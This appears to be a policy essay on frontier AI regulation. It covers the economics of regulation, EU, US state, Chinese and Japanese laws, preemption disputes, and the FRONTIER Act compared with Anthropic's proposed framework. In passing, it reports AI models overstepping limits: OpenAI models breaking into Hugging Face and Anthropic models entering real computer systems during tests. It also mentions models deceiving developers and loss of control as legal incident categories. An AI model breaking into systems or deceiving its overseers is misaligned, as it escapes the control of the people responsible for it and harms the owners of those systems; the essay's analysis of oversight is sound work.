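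Rogers attributes the decline partly to liability. Complying with the old rules had given companies a defence in court, which they lost when the rules ended. Safety improved most at large companies, as Shavell's theory would predict, because they had the most to lose in a lawsuit.

Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, doubted the safety result in an earlier version of the study. The FDA's database began to include more kinds of accident report during the 1990s, around the time many devices moved to the lowest class, so older figures are a poor guide to what would have happened without the move. The later version also measures the share of reports that involve serious harm, which this problem affects less. Fiedler also thought the results for devices moved out of the highest class probably wouldn't apply to those that stayed in it, because the two groups have very different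 profiles.

Rogers limits the argument to mature products. While engineers are still discovering how a device can fail, he expects looser rules to increase both innovation and risk. Frontier models are at that stage, since even their developers don't know everything the models can do. His results therefore support loosening AI rules as evidence accumulates, much as American biologists did with the rules on gene splicing, but they don't support skipping tests at the start.

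### Whether rules can stimulate innovation

The business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules could benefit even the companies that must obey them. Economists distinguish three versions of this *Porter hypothesis*. The weak version is that rules lead companies to innovate more, and the strong version is that they also make companies more productive or competitive. The narrow version is that flexible rules, such as a tax on pollution, work better than orders to install particular equipment.

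Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, reviewed 84 highly cited studies and found that researchers rejected the weak version of the hypothesis, that environmental regulation increases innovation, much less often than the other two versions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined the results of 58 papers and also found that regulation increased green innovation. This isn't very surprising, because a company that has to cut its emissions will probably invent ways to do so. A count of green patents doesn't show what else its engineers might have invented without the regulation.

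Evidence that rules pay for themselves is weaker. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezlepretre and Sato, 2017) found that environmental rules did some short-term harm to trade, employment and productivity, though it was small compared with general trends in production. The resulting inventions didn't seem to earn companies enough to cover the cost of the rules. *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?* (Lu and Pless, 2025) found an exception in China, where a rule from the late 1990s raised productivity by 5% among regulated companies in less polluting industries. But part of the gain came from companies closing, and when the least productive companies close, the average rises even if no other company improves. The OECD calls the evidence on the Porter hypothesis inconclusive so far.

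If AI follows the same pattern, a rule that requires developers to secure their models will improve security, but developers shouldn't expect to profit from it. The lack of profit is not an argument against the rule, because people can benefit in ways that don't appear in a company's accounts, as they do when a factory pollutes the air less.

### Accidents that never happened

Aviation has the best safety record of the industries that need prior approval. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. With 4 billion boardings a year, the earlier rate would mean about 11,400 deaths a year and the later rate about 290.

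Nobody knows how much of the improvement is due to regulation. Arnold Barnett, who co-wrote the study, credits better technology and extensive training as well as the work of the American regulator and accident investigators. Passengers in the group of countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the group with the best. Airlines in both groups buy many of the same aircraft, so technology alone can't explain the difference, but poorer countries also have less money for airports, maintenance and pilots. Strict rules haven't stopped flying from becoming a huge industry.

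Both the harms and the benefits of regulation are hard to see. Patients don't miss a medicine that nobody developed, and passengers don't know that an inspector prevented a crash. Comparing countries can help. Doctors in Europe had stents that American doctors lacked. Thalidomide caused birth defects in Germany, but most American families were spared because the FDA held up the drug.

The disasters that regulation prevents are harder to count than its costs. New drugs, apps and patents appear every year, so researchers soon notice a shortage, but a rare disaster may not occur during the years they study. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a $1,000 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It saves $5 billion a year on average. But even without the rule, there would be about a 90% chance of no accident in a decade, and researchers studying an accident-free decade under the rule would find only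 its costs.

Statistics on innovation tend to make rules against rare disasters look worse than they are, but officials have reasons to make such rules too strict. An official who approves a deadly drug may have to explain it to Congress, while one who delays a good drug will probably never hear from the people it would have saved.

### What AI rules have cost so far

The European Union's AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by as much as 17%. For general-purpose models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) gives a much lower figure of 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in each model. The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules and made its forecast before lawmakers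 settled the final text.

These figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because some compliance work is much the same for a small project as for a large one. A €400,000 bill is 20% of the cost of a €2 million project but 0.04% of a €1 billion one. The same law could therefore be a trivial expense for a frontier developer and a serious one for a small company selling hiring software.

California puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For such a company, a hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be less than 1% of revenue. A delayed release could cost much more, and compliance estimates usually leave that out.

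Some companies have withheld or delayed products in Europe. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which declined to release an advanced model there, citing regulatory uncertainty. But a company's stated reason is weak evidence of the AI Act's effects, because Europe also has strict privacy laws and withholding a model is a way to put pressure on lawmakers. The website Live in the Future reports a survey by the App Association, an industry group, in which 60% of small and medium-sized technology companies in the European Union and Britain faced delayed access to frontier models. The group has an interest in showing that regulation is costly, and the AI Act isn't law in Britain, so the figure can't measure the act's effects.

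Investment figures are even harder to interpret. American AI companies were attracting far more money than European ones long before the AI Act, so a gap in 2026 doesn't show what the law has cost. The act also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so, as with the GDPR, it is hard to find unaffected companies for comparison.

This evidence is too limited to show that AI regulation has been either ruinous or harmless. It consists mainly of forecasts, a survey and a company's explanation of its own decision, and none of it measures harm prevented. A better study would follow the same models in countries with and without a rule, as Grennan and Town did with stents, and record both what customers lost and any harm that occurred.

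### The argument from competition with China

Many opponents of strict AI rules in the United States say the rules would let China take the lead in AI. This argument assumes that the lead matters, that the rules would slow American companies enough for China to overtake them, and that China wouldn't restrict its own companies.

How much a country's lead in AI matters depends on how the technology develops. If models soon begin to improve themselves, a few months' head start could grow into a decisive advantage. If AI is a normal technology, a country's strength will depend more on how well its factories, hospitals and armies use it, and having the second-best model will be a minor disadvantage. People who expect rapid self-improvement therefore have the strongest reason to fear both losing the race and the winner losing control of its models.

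The American lead was short in 2026. Epoch AI's average gap of four months between the best closed and open-weight models is a rough guide to it. If Chinese companies carry on at full speed, various measures would have roughly these effects:

| Measure in the United States | Loss from a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 30-day review before each release | 1 month, for released models only |
| 90-day review before each release | 3 months, for released models only |
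| Innovation slows by 5.7%, as under the French labour rules | About 0.7 months every year |
| Six-month halt to training | The whole lead |

A review does less damage than the table suggests, because a company can train its next model while the government examines the last one. A delay may also slow any Chinese rivals that rely on distillation. A halt to training has no such offsetting benefit for American companies.

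The length of the review still matters. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that President Trump abandoned a draft order in May that would have given the government 90 days. Under the order he signed in June, the government asks for up to 30. Whatever his reasons, the 60-day difference is about half of a four-month lead.

The American lead over China also depends on computing power. Decisions about chip exports, such as the loosening of controls on Nvidia's H200 in January, could affect that lead more than a month-long review does, so a government worried about China can still regulate its own companies. But chips don't guarantee a lead, since Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models.

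China regulates AI. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many chatbots to the public. These checks are largely about political content, so they are little evidence of whether China would restrict models that help with hacking or biological weapons. But Chinese developers have nearly caught up with American ones despite this form of prior approval, so checks before release are evidently compatible with rapid progress, though the developers might have gone faster without them.

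If China refuses to limit dangerous capabilities, a long American halt would protect people less, because a Chinese open-weight model could do the same harm a few months later. If China is willing to limit them, an agreement like Plan A could slow both countries without putting either at a disadvantage. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a short test before release or a duty to report accidents, which would reduce American companies' lead only slightly.

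## AI laws already in force

California and the European Union require frontier AI developers to report serious incidents, and Chinese regulators check a chatbot before its developer can offer it to the public. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, so the main American rules come from the states.

### The European Union

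The European Union's 2024 AI Act classifies most AI systems by use. It bans a few uses, including systems that manipulate people or score them unfairly, and classifies others as *high-risk*. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. Sellers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Sellers of programs that recommend films will not have these duties.

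A language model can be used for many purposes, so the act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

Providers have heavier duties if their model poses a *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm, for example through weapons, hacking or loss of human control. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose the risk, and the Commission, the Union's executive, can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

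Providers must notify the European Commission while still developing a model with systemic risk, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this includes open-source models. Under the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, they must also test the model by attacking it, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties apply even if the provider gives the model away.

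In July 2026 the Union postponed some of the act's rules in a *digital omnibus*, a law that amends several others at once. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) blames late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities. The timetable is now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Original bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
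| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; chatbots must identify themselves as AI |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for standalone high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The rules for standalone uses will take effect 16 months late, and those for products a year late. Most systems already on sale by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company first sells a recruitment program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers after the rules take effect without meeting the new requirements. As a result, Europe's strictest rules in force in December 2026, apart from the bans, were those for models, even though Europe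 is known for regulating uses.

The European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, examine a model, order changes and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

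Enforcement of the EU's AI Act started slowly. In July two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, complained that the Union had found out from a company blog. The journalist 高 (2026) reports his criticism in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* and adds that by March only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office to contact about enforcement. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed since.

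*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. That is about four for each frontier developer in the world. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these declarations, for example on how much computation a company used. Uuk writes for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, but the objection is reasonable, because a law that relies on companies' own tests needs somebody who can tell when the tests are poor.

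### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, but neither takes effect until January 2027.

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, what they will do if they find them, and how they protect their models' weights from theft. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

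| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

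Each developer writes its own framework, so these laws mostly make companies keep their own promises. A company that breaks a promise to stop at a certain level of danger can face a penalty, but one that made a vaguer promise may not. Illinois's audits will make broken promises easier to find because the company must publish a redacted version of each report, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

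The incident reports also probably leave out the near misses from which regulators could learn most. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A break-in like the ones of 2026, where nobody was hurt and the model concealed nothing, probably wouldn't count.

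The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue could pay $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois and $300 million under the European limit. A lawsuit by the state attorney general would also bring bad publicity, but a company could easily decide that a delayed release would cost more than the fine.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the final law. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's, and she and the legislature settled on a compromise that used much of the Californian text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final law left out the ban on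 risky releases, but it gave New York's financial regulator broad power to make further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the state could tighten its requirements without a new statute.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and harm to open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Both companies will have to obey the law, but they had already published safety frameworks, so complying will take them less new work than it would take a competitor without one.

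### China and Japan

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require security assessments and registration for services that could influence public opinion. They also make a company responsible for its system's output, which must respect "core socialist values". If the company finds illegal content, it must stop the system from producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

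*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from a Chinese standards committee in 2024, describes how a company prepares for the assessment. The company needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. It needs another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second test keeps companies from passing the first with a chatbot that won't discuss anything sensitive.

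Since September 2025, companies in China must also label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. Europe has adopted a similar rule. The purposes differ somewhat, since the Chinese government also uses its control of online content to suppress dissent, but labels on fake videos help viewers in both places.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad but not foreigners who use them through a website or an app. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. These controls could make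 Chinese models harder to obtain abroad, but they don't affect which models a company may release at home.

Japan's law is much lighter. Its AI promotion act, fully in force since September 2025, commits the government to a national strategy and research. If an AI system violates people's rights, the government can investigate and give the company advice. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the act sets no fines. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply, so a company that ignores the advice isn't necessarily free to carry on.

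### Regulating uses, models or companies

The case for regulating uses is that the same model can suggest a recipe or rank job applicants, and only ranking applicants can unfairly deny someone a job. A rule about hiring leaves the harmless use unregulated, and regulators who already enforce discrimination law know what to look for. The rule also stays relevant when a company replaces its model. But rules about uses miss dangers that don't depend on the intended use. When Anthropic's models entered real computer systems during tests, nobody was using them for recruitment, credit scoring or anything else on the European list.

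Regulating models deals with a danger at its source. If a model will help anybody write a computer virus, so may thousands of products built on it, and the developer can fix this much more easily than the customers can. A hospital that buys a scheduling assistant can't be expected to test it for knowledge of virology. But it is difficult to decide which models to cover. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. On that estimate, abilities that take 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, which is below the American threshold, and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is below the European one. The European Commission could still designate such a model individually, but it wouldn't count as a frontier model under the American definitions.

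Regulating companies lets the law cover decisions they make before they have a product, such as how securely they run tests and how they use unreleased models in their own research. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act covers only models that a provider places on the European market, and excludes models used solely for research before then. California, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A revenue threshold also spares universities and small firms. But a start-up may raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it has any revenue, and it would then escape most of the duties in all three states, even if the model were dangerous.

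Most laws combine these approaches, which can close gaps or open new ones. Europe regulates uses and models separately, so a system that escapes the rules for uses may still contain a regulated model. The American states set one threshold for models and another for companies, and a developer must pass both before the main duties apply. This leaves out small companies with powerful models and large companies with efficient ones.

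### The American dispute over preemption

*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. Supporters argue that because developers sell the same model throughout the country, one large state's rule can end up governing everyone. A company that has to pay for an audit under Illinois law will probably not build a separate, unaudited model for Texas, so the law also affects Texans, who had no say in it.

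On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". He wanted to avoid "50 discordant State ones", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

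The order didn't cancel any state law. An executive order instructs federal officials, who can defeat a state law only by persuading a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or a valid federal rule. Congress hadn't passed a national AI standard, so the state laws had little to conflict with. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested each federal attempt at preemption since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can override state AI laws. A dispute over Colorado's AI law had reached the courts by October.

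The complaint that state laws are inconsistent is also weaker for frontier developers than for other companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois together amount to a national framework. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and pays for a yearly audit will satisfy most of what all three require. Companies that sell AI for hiring or lending face a more varied set of state laws. Illinois lawmakers evidently see the appeal of a single set of rules, since SB 315 bars the state's cities and counties from regulating AI.

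In a national framework published in March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state laws that unduly burden AI, and that it rely on existing agencies instead of creating a new AI regulator. If Congress did only this, frontier developers would be freed from their duties under the three state laws and take on few new ones.

The Great American AI Act, a House draft published on June 4, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. If the suspension ran from 2027 to 2029, each of these developers would have six federal audits in that time. Under Illinois law it will have two, because the state's audits begin in 2028.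 Developers would therefore face more frequent outside checks with preemption than without it, although the frequency of audits doesn't show how thorough they would be.

House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed its suspension of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte also helped introduce the FRONTIER Act.

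The details of a preemption law matter more than whether it preempts. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the House draft targeted state laws on AI development. A state might then lose the power to require a safety framework but keep its laws on, for example, how landlords use AI. Lawyers would probably argue about the boundary, because a rule on what landlords may use can force a developer to change its model. A federal law can also set a minimum and let states go further, which would protect people in states with no AI law but wouldn't give companies a single set of rules.

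By early December, Congress had not decided whether to remove state AI rules. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Congress is therefore less likely to pass a bill that only removes state rules, though a divided government could still agree on stricter national rules.

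### Approval before release

The laws fall at different points on the range from information to prohibition:

| Law | Main instruments | Who decides | Approval before a frontier model's release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Research, information and advice | Government, without fines | No |
| California and New York | Disclosure and incident reports | Developers write the frameworks; state officials enforce them | No |
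| Illinois | The same, plus audits | Outside auditors and the attorney general | No |
| European Union | Bans on some uses, safety standards, disclosure, power to withdraw a model | AI Office and national authorities | No |
| China | Registration, security assessment, content rules and labels | Government regulators | In practice, for services offered to the Chinese public |

A European provider has to tell the Commission about a model with systemic risk, but can release the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission can act after release, which may be soon enough for a closed model but too late for an open-weight one. Once the postponed rules apply, some high-risk systems, including certain facial recognition systems, will need an outside assessment before sale. This is prior approval of a particular product, similar to that for medical devices.

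China comes closest to requiring approval for models themselves, since a chatbot that fails the assessment can't legally launch to the public. But the Interim Measures cover services offered to people in mainland China and exempt research and development that isn't offered to them. A developer that publishes its model's weights for foreigners to download isn't clearly offering such a service, and Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open-weight models since these rules took effect.

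## Audits and the power to block a model

California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, and from 2028 Illinois will also require them to pay for outside audits. Neither state lets an official block a dangerous release. Several 2026 proposals would give the federal government that power by statute, which would make control stricter than now but base it on ordinary law.

Earlier proposals relied on licences. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. That July, Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* called for safety standards, a way to enforce them, and a duty to register and report, and discussed licensing as one option. Congress passed no such law.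 The main proposals of 2026 rely on audits instead, and let companies release models without asking permission first.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic supported the state laws, but in June 2026 it argued that AI was advancing too fast for transparency to be enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay alongside the company's Advanced AI Framework. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards. He also wanted to make the testing in President Trump's June order compulsory.

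Anthropic's framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It covers four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over a model, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each company would test for these, publish the results and report on its overall level of risk every six months. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of that report, including any disagreement with its conclusions. The company generally couldn't restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information.

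A government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The company hasn't completed the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator found that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, forbid the company to release further models until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. It also suggests limiting the agency to the four grounds, so that officials couldn't act on their own view of the danger. That would make it harder for officials to punish an unpopular company, but also leave the agency powerless if it saw a danger the evaluator had missed.

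Anthropic presents these remedies and safeguards as options legislators can combine, and says they could start with a lighter version. The company therefore says much more clearly that a power to block models should exist than how it should work.

### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

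| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; report on internal use every three months |
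| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a company has kept the promises in its safety framework, while a verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether those promises are good enough. A company that promised to test its models for hacking skills once a year and did so would pass the audit, but a verifier could object that once a year is not often enough.

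If a verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether that is adequate. The Department of Commerce receives the results. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, compared with a maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois. But the bill sets no penalty for a company that tells the verifier its advice is wrong and ignores it.

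The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that the bill would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois without a transition period. Companies would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, so for some months they might have no enforceable duty to have one. The largest developers could wait even longer before hiring a verifier. If the bill became law in January 2027, Commerce would have about six months to write the licensing rules, and these developers would have a year from the first licence to hire one.

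Anthropic argues that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The FRONTIER Act probably isn't, because its only power to block a model for being too risky is a temporary emergency order. Unlike Anthropic's framework, it also has no protection for whistleblowers.

The FRONTIER Act was not law in early December 2026. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, and in September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending before a House committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

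Senate negotiators wanted a stronger measure that would make AI companies take reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which include federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Her party won the Senate in November, so she will probably lead the committee in the next Congress.

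Until Congress acts, much depends on the states. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Verifiers would apply an unusual standard, accepting a company's safeguards if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An alternative is a fixed ceiling, which forbids any model whose risk exceeds a set level, however useful the model is.

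The two standards can give opposite answers. In this made-up example, the possible catastrophe is a million deaths, and each life counts as $10 million, roughly the value American agencies use:

| Model | Benefits per year | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected loss per year | Benefits outweigh risk? | Below a ceiling of 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular assistant | $200 billion | 1 in 100 | $100 billion | Yes | No |
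| Specialist tool | $0.3 billion | 1 in 20,000 | $0.5 billion | No | Yes |

Few people would knowingly accept a 1% yearly chance of a million deaths in exchange for a better assistant, but the FRONTIER Act's standard would allow it. The standard also doesn't require every worthwhile precaution. If spending $1 billion a year halved the assistant's risk, it would save $50 billion a year in expected losses, but the model would pass without that spending.

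The result also depends on the baseline for measuring benefits, which the bill doesn't specify. If an older assistant already provides $180 billion of the benefits, the new one adds only $20 billion, less than its $100 billion expected loss.

Regulators still have good reason to count benefits. Drug regulators accept side effects in a cancer medicine that they would never allow in a headache pill. In Jones's calculations, the highest acceptable risk was several times greater if AI also doubled life expectancy. A rigid ceiling could keep a very valuable model off the market because its risk was slightly too high. But a cancer patient chooses to take the medicine and gets the benefit, whereas people who never use an AI model could die in a catastrophe it causes. That is a reason to set a ceiling on risk as well, and to weigh benefits only for models below it.

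Both standards require someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can do reliably. The benefit standard also requires a forecast of the benefits, and the developer would have to supply much of it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) avoids the problem by having government agencies define levels of hazard and the safeguards that each requires, as they do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. A verifier would then check whether a model can help a novice make a virus and, if so, whether its developer has the required protections. These questions are also hard to answer, but testers can investigate them.

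### From training to release

Suppose a company called Alder trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over three years it has taken in $8 billion, nearly all of it from AI, and spent $15 billion on AI, so it is in the FRONTIER Act's top tier and within the scope of Anthropic's framework.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder has to register before it trains the model. Registration requires forms and a fee but no proof of safety. Once the model works, Alder's engineers start using it in their own research. Every three months, the company must send the government a summary of the risks of internal use, which its verifier must also examine. Under Anthropic's framework, Alder would discuss the model in its next six-monthly report if the model was substantially riskier than those on sale.

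Tests then show that the model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Alder adds filters to stop this. The outside reviewers think the filters are too easy to get around, but Alder disagrees and plans to launch on Monday.

Neither scheme requires Alder to get permission. The FRONTIER Act lets it publish its report on the model and launch the same day. If the verifier decides that its earlier approval no longer holds, it has a week to report this. Alder then has up to three weeks to send the government a reply, along with the verifier's opinion of that reply, and customers can use the model in the meantime.

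The schemes differ most in who could stop the model and why:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order; or a court, at the request of a federal or state attorney general | A government agency, possibly only through a court |
| On what ground | Imminent catastrophic risk; or a breach of Alder's own safety framework | Missing or inadequate reviews; or a finding of significant catastrophic risk |
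| Before Monday's launch? | Yes, if either ground applies | Only if Alder hasn't corrected an earlier violation |

Under Anthropic's scheme, the agency could probably act on the reviewers' finding after the launch, because the scheme requires only a significant risk. The FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophic risk, but it defines this as a risk that is present or impending, so the Secretary needn't show that a catastrophe itself is about to happen. A model with weak filters might meet that test before anyone had misused it, though Alder could dispute that the risk was material. A court could also intervene if Alder had promised in its framework not to release such a model, but enforcing these promises gives companies a reason to promise less.

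If Alder publishes the model's weights on Monday, any power that takes effect after release comes too late. The FRONTIER Act would require a report by the time of publication, but no waiting period. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the American think tank Third Way, instead recommends compulsory vetting before release. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get the model first, and any decision to block it would be temporary and, where possible, reversible. This would be prior approval, which has the drawback of delaying releases.

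### Whether tests and auditors are good enough

Outside reviews are only as good as the available tests. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would build a national framework on the state laws and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the proposal looks like a list of duties, although its most important requirements depend on things that have to come first. Requiring a company to pass an evaluation achieves little if nobody has agreed on how to conduct it.

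The FRONTIER Act could run into this problem at its first step. Before licensing a verifier, Commerce must find that every element of the verifier's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable safety. If officials took that literally, they might never license anyone, and the duty to hire a verifier starts only once one is licensed. If they were lenient, they would be certifying methods that may not work. The bill also funds the new office only through registration fees.

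Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. It proposes starting with reviews of the companies' own reports while the government funds evaluators and sets standards for them. That seems sensible, because a reviewer can notice that a company skipped an obvious test even when nobody can measure the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for outsiders to assess companies' safety and security practices. But immature tests are a reason to be careful about blocking models based on one evaluator's opinion.

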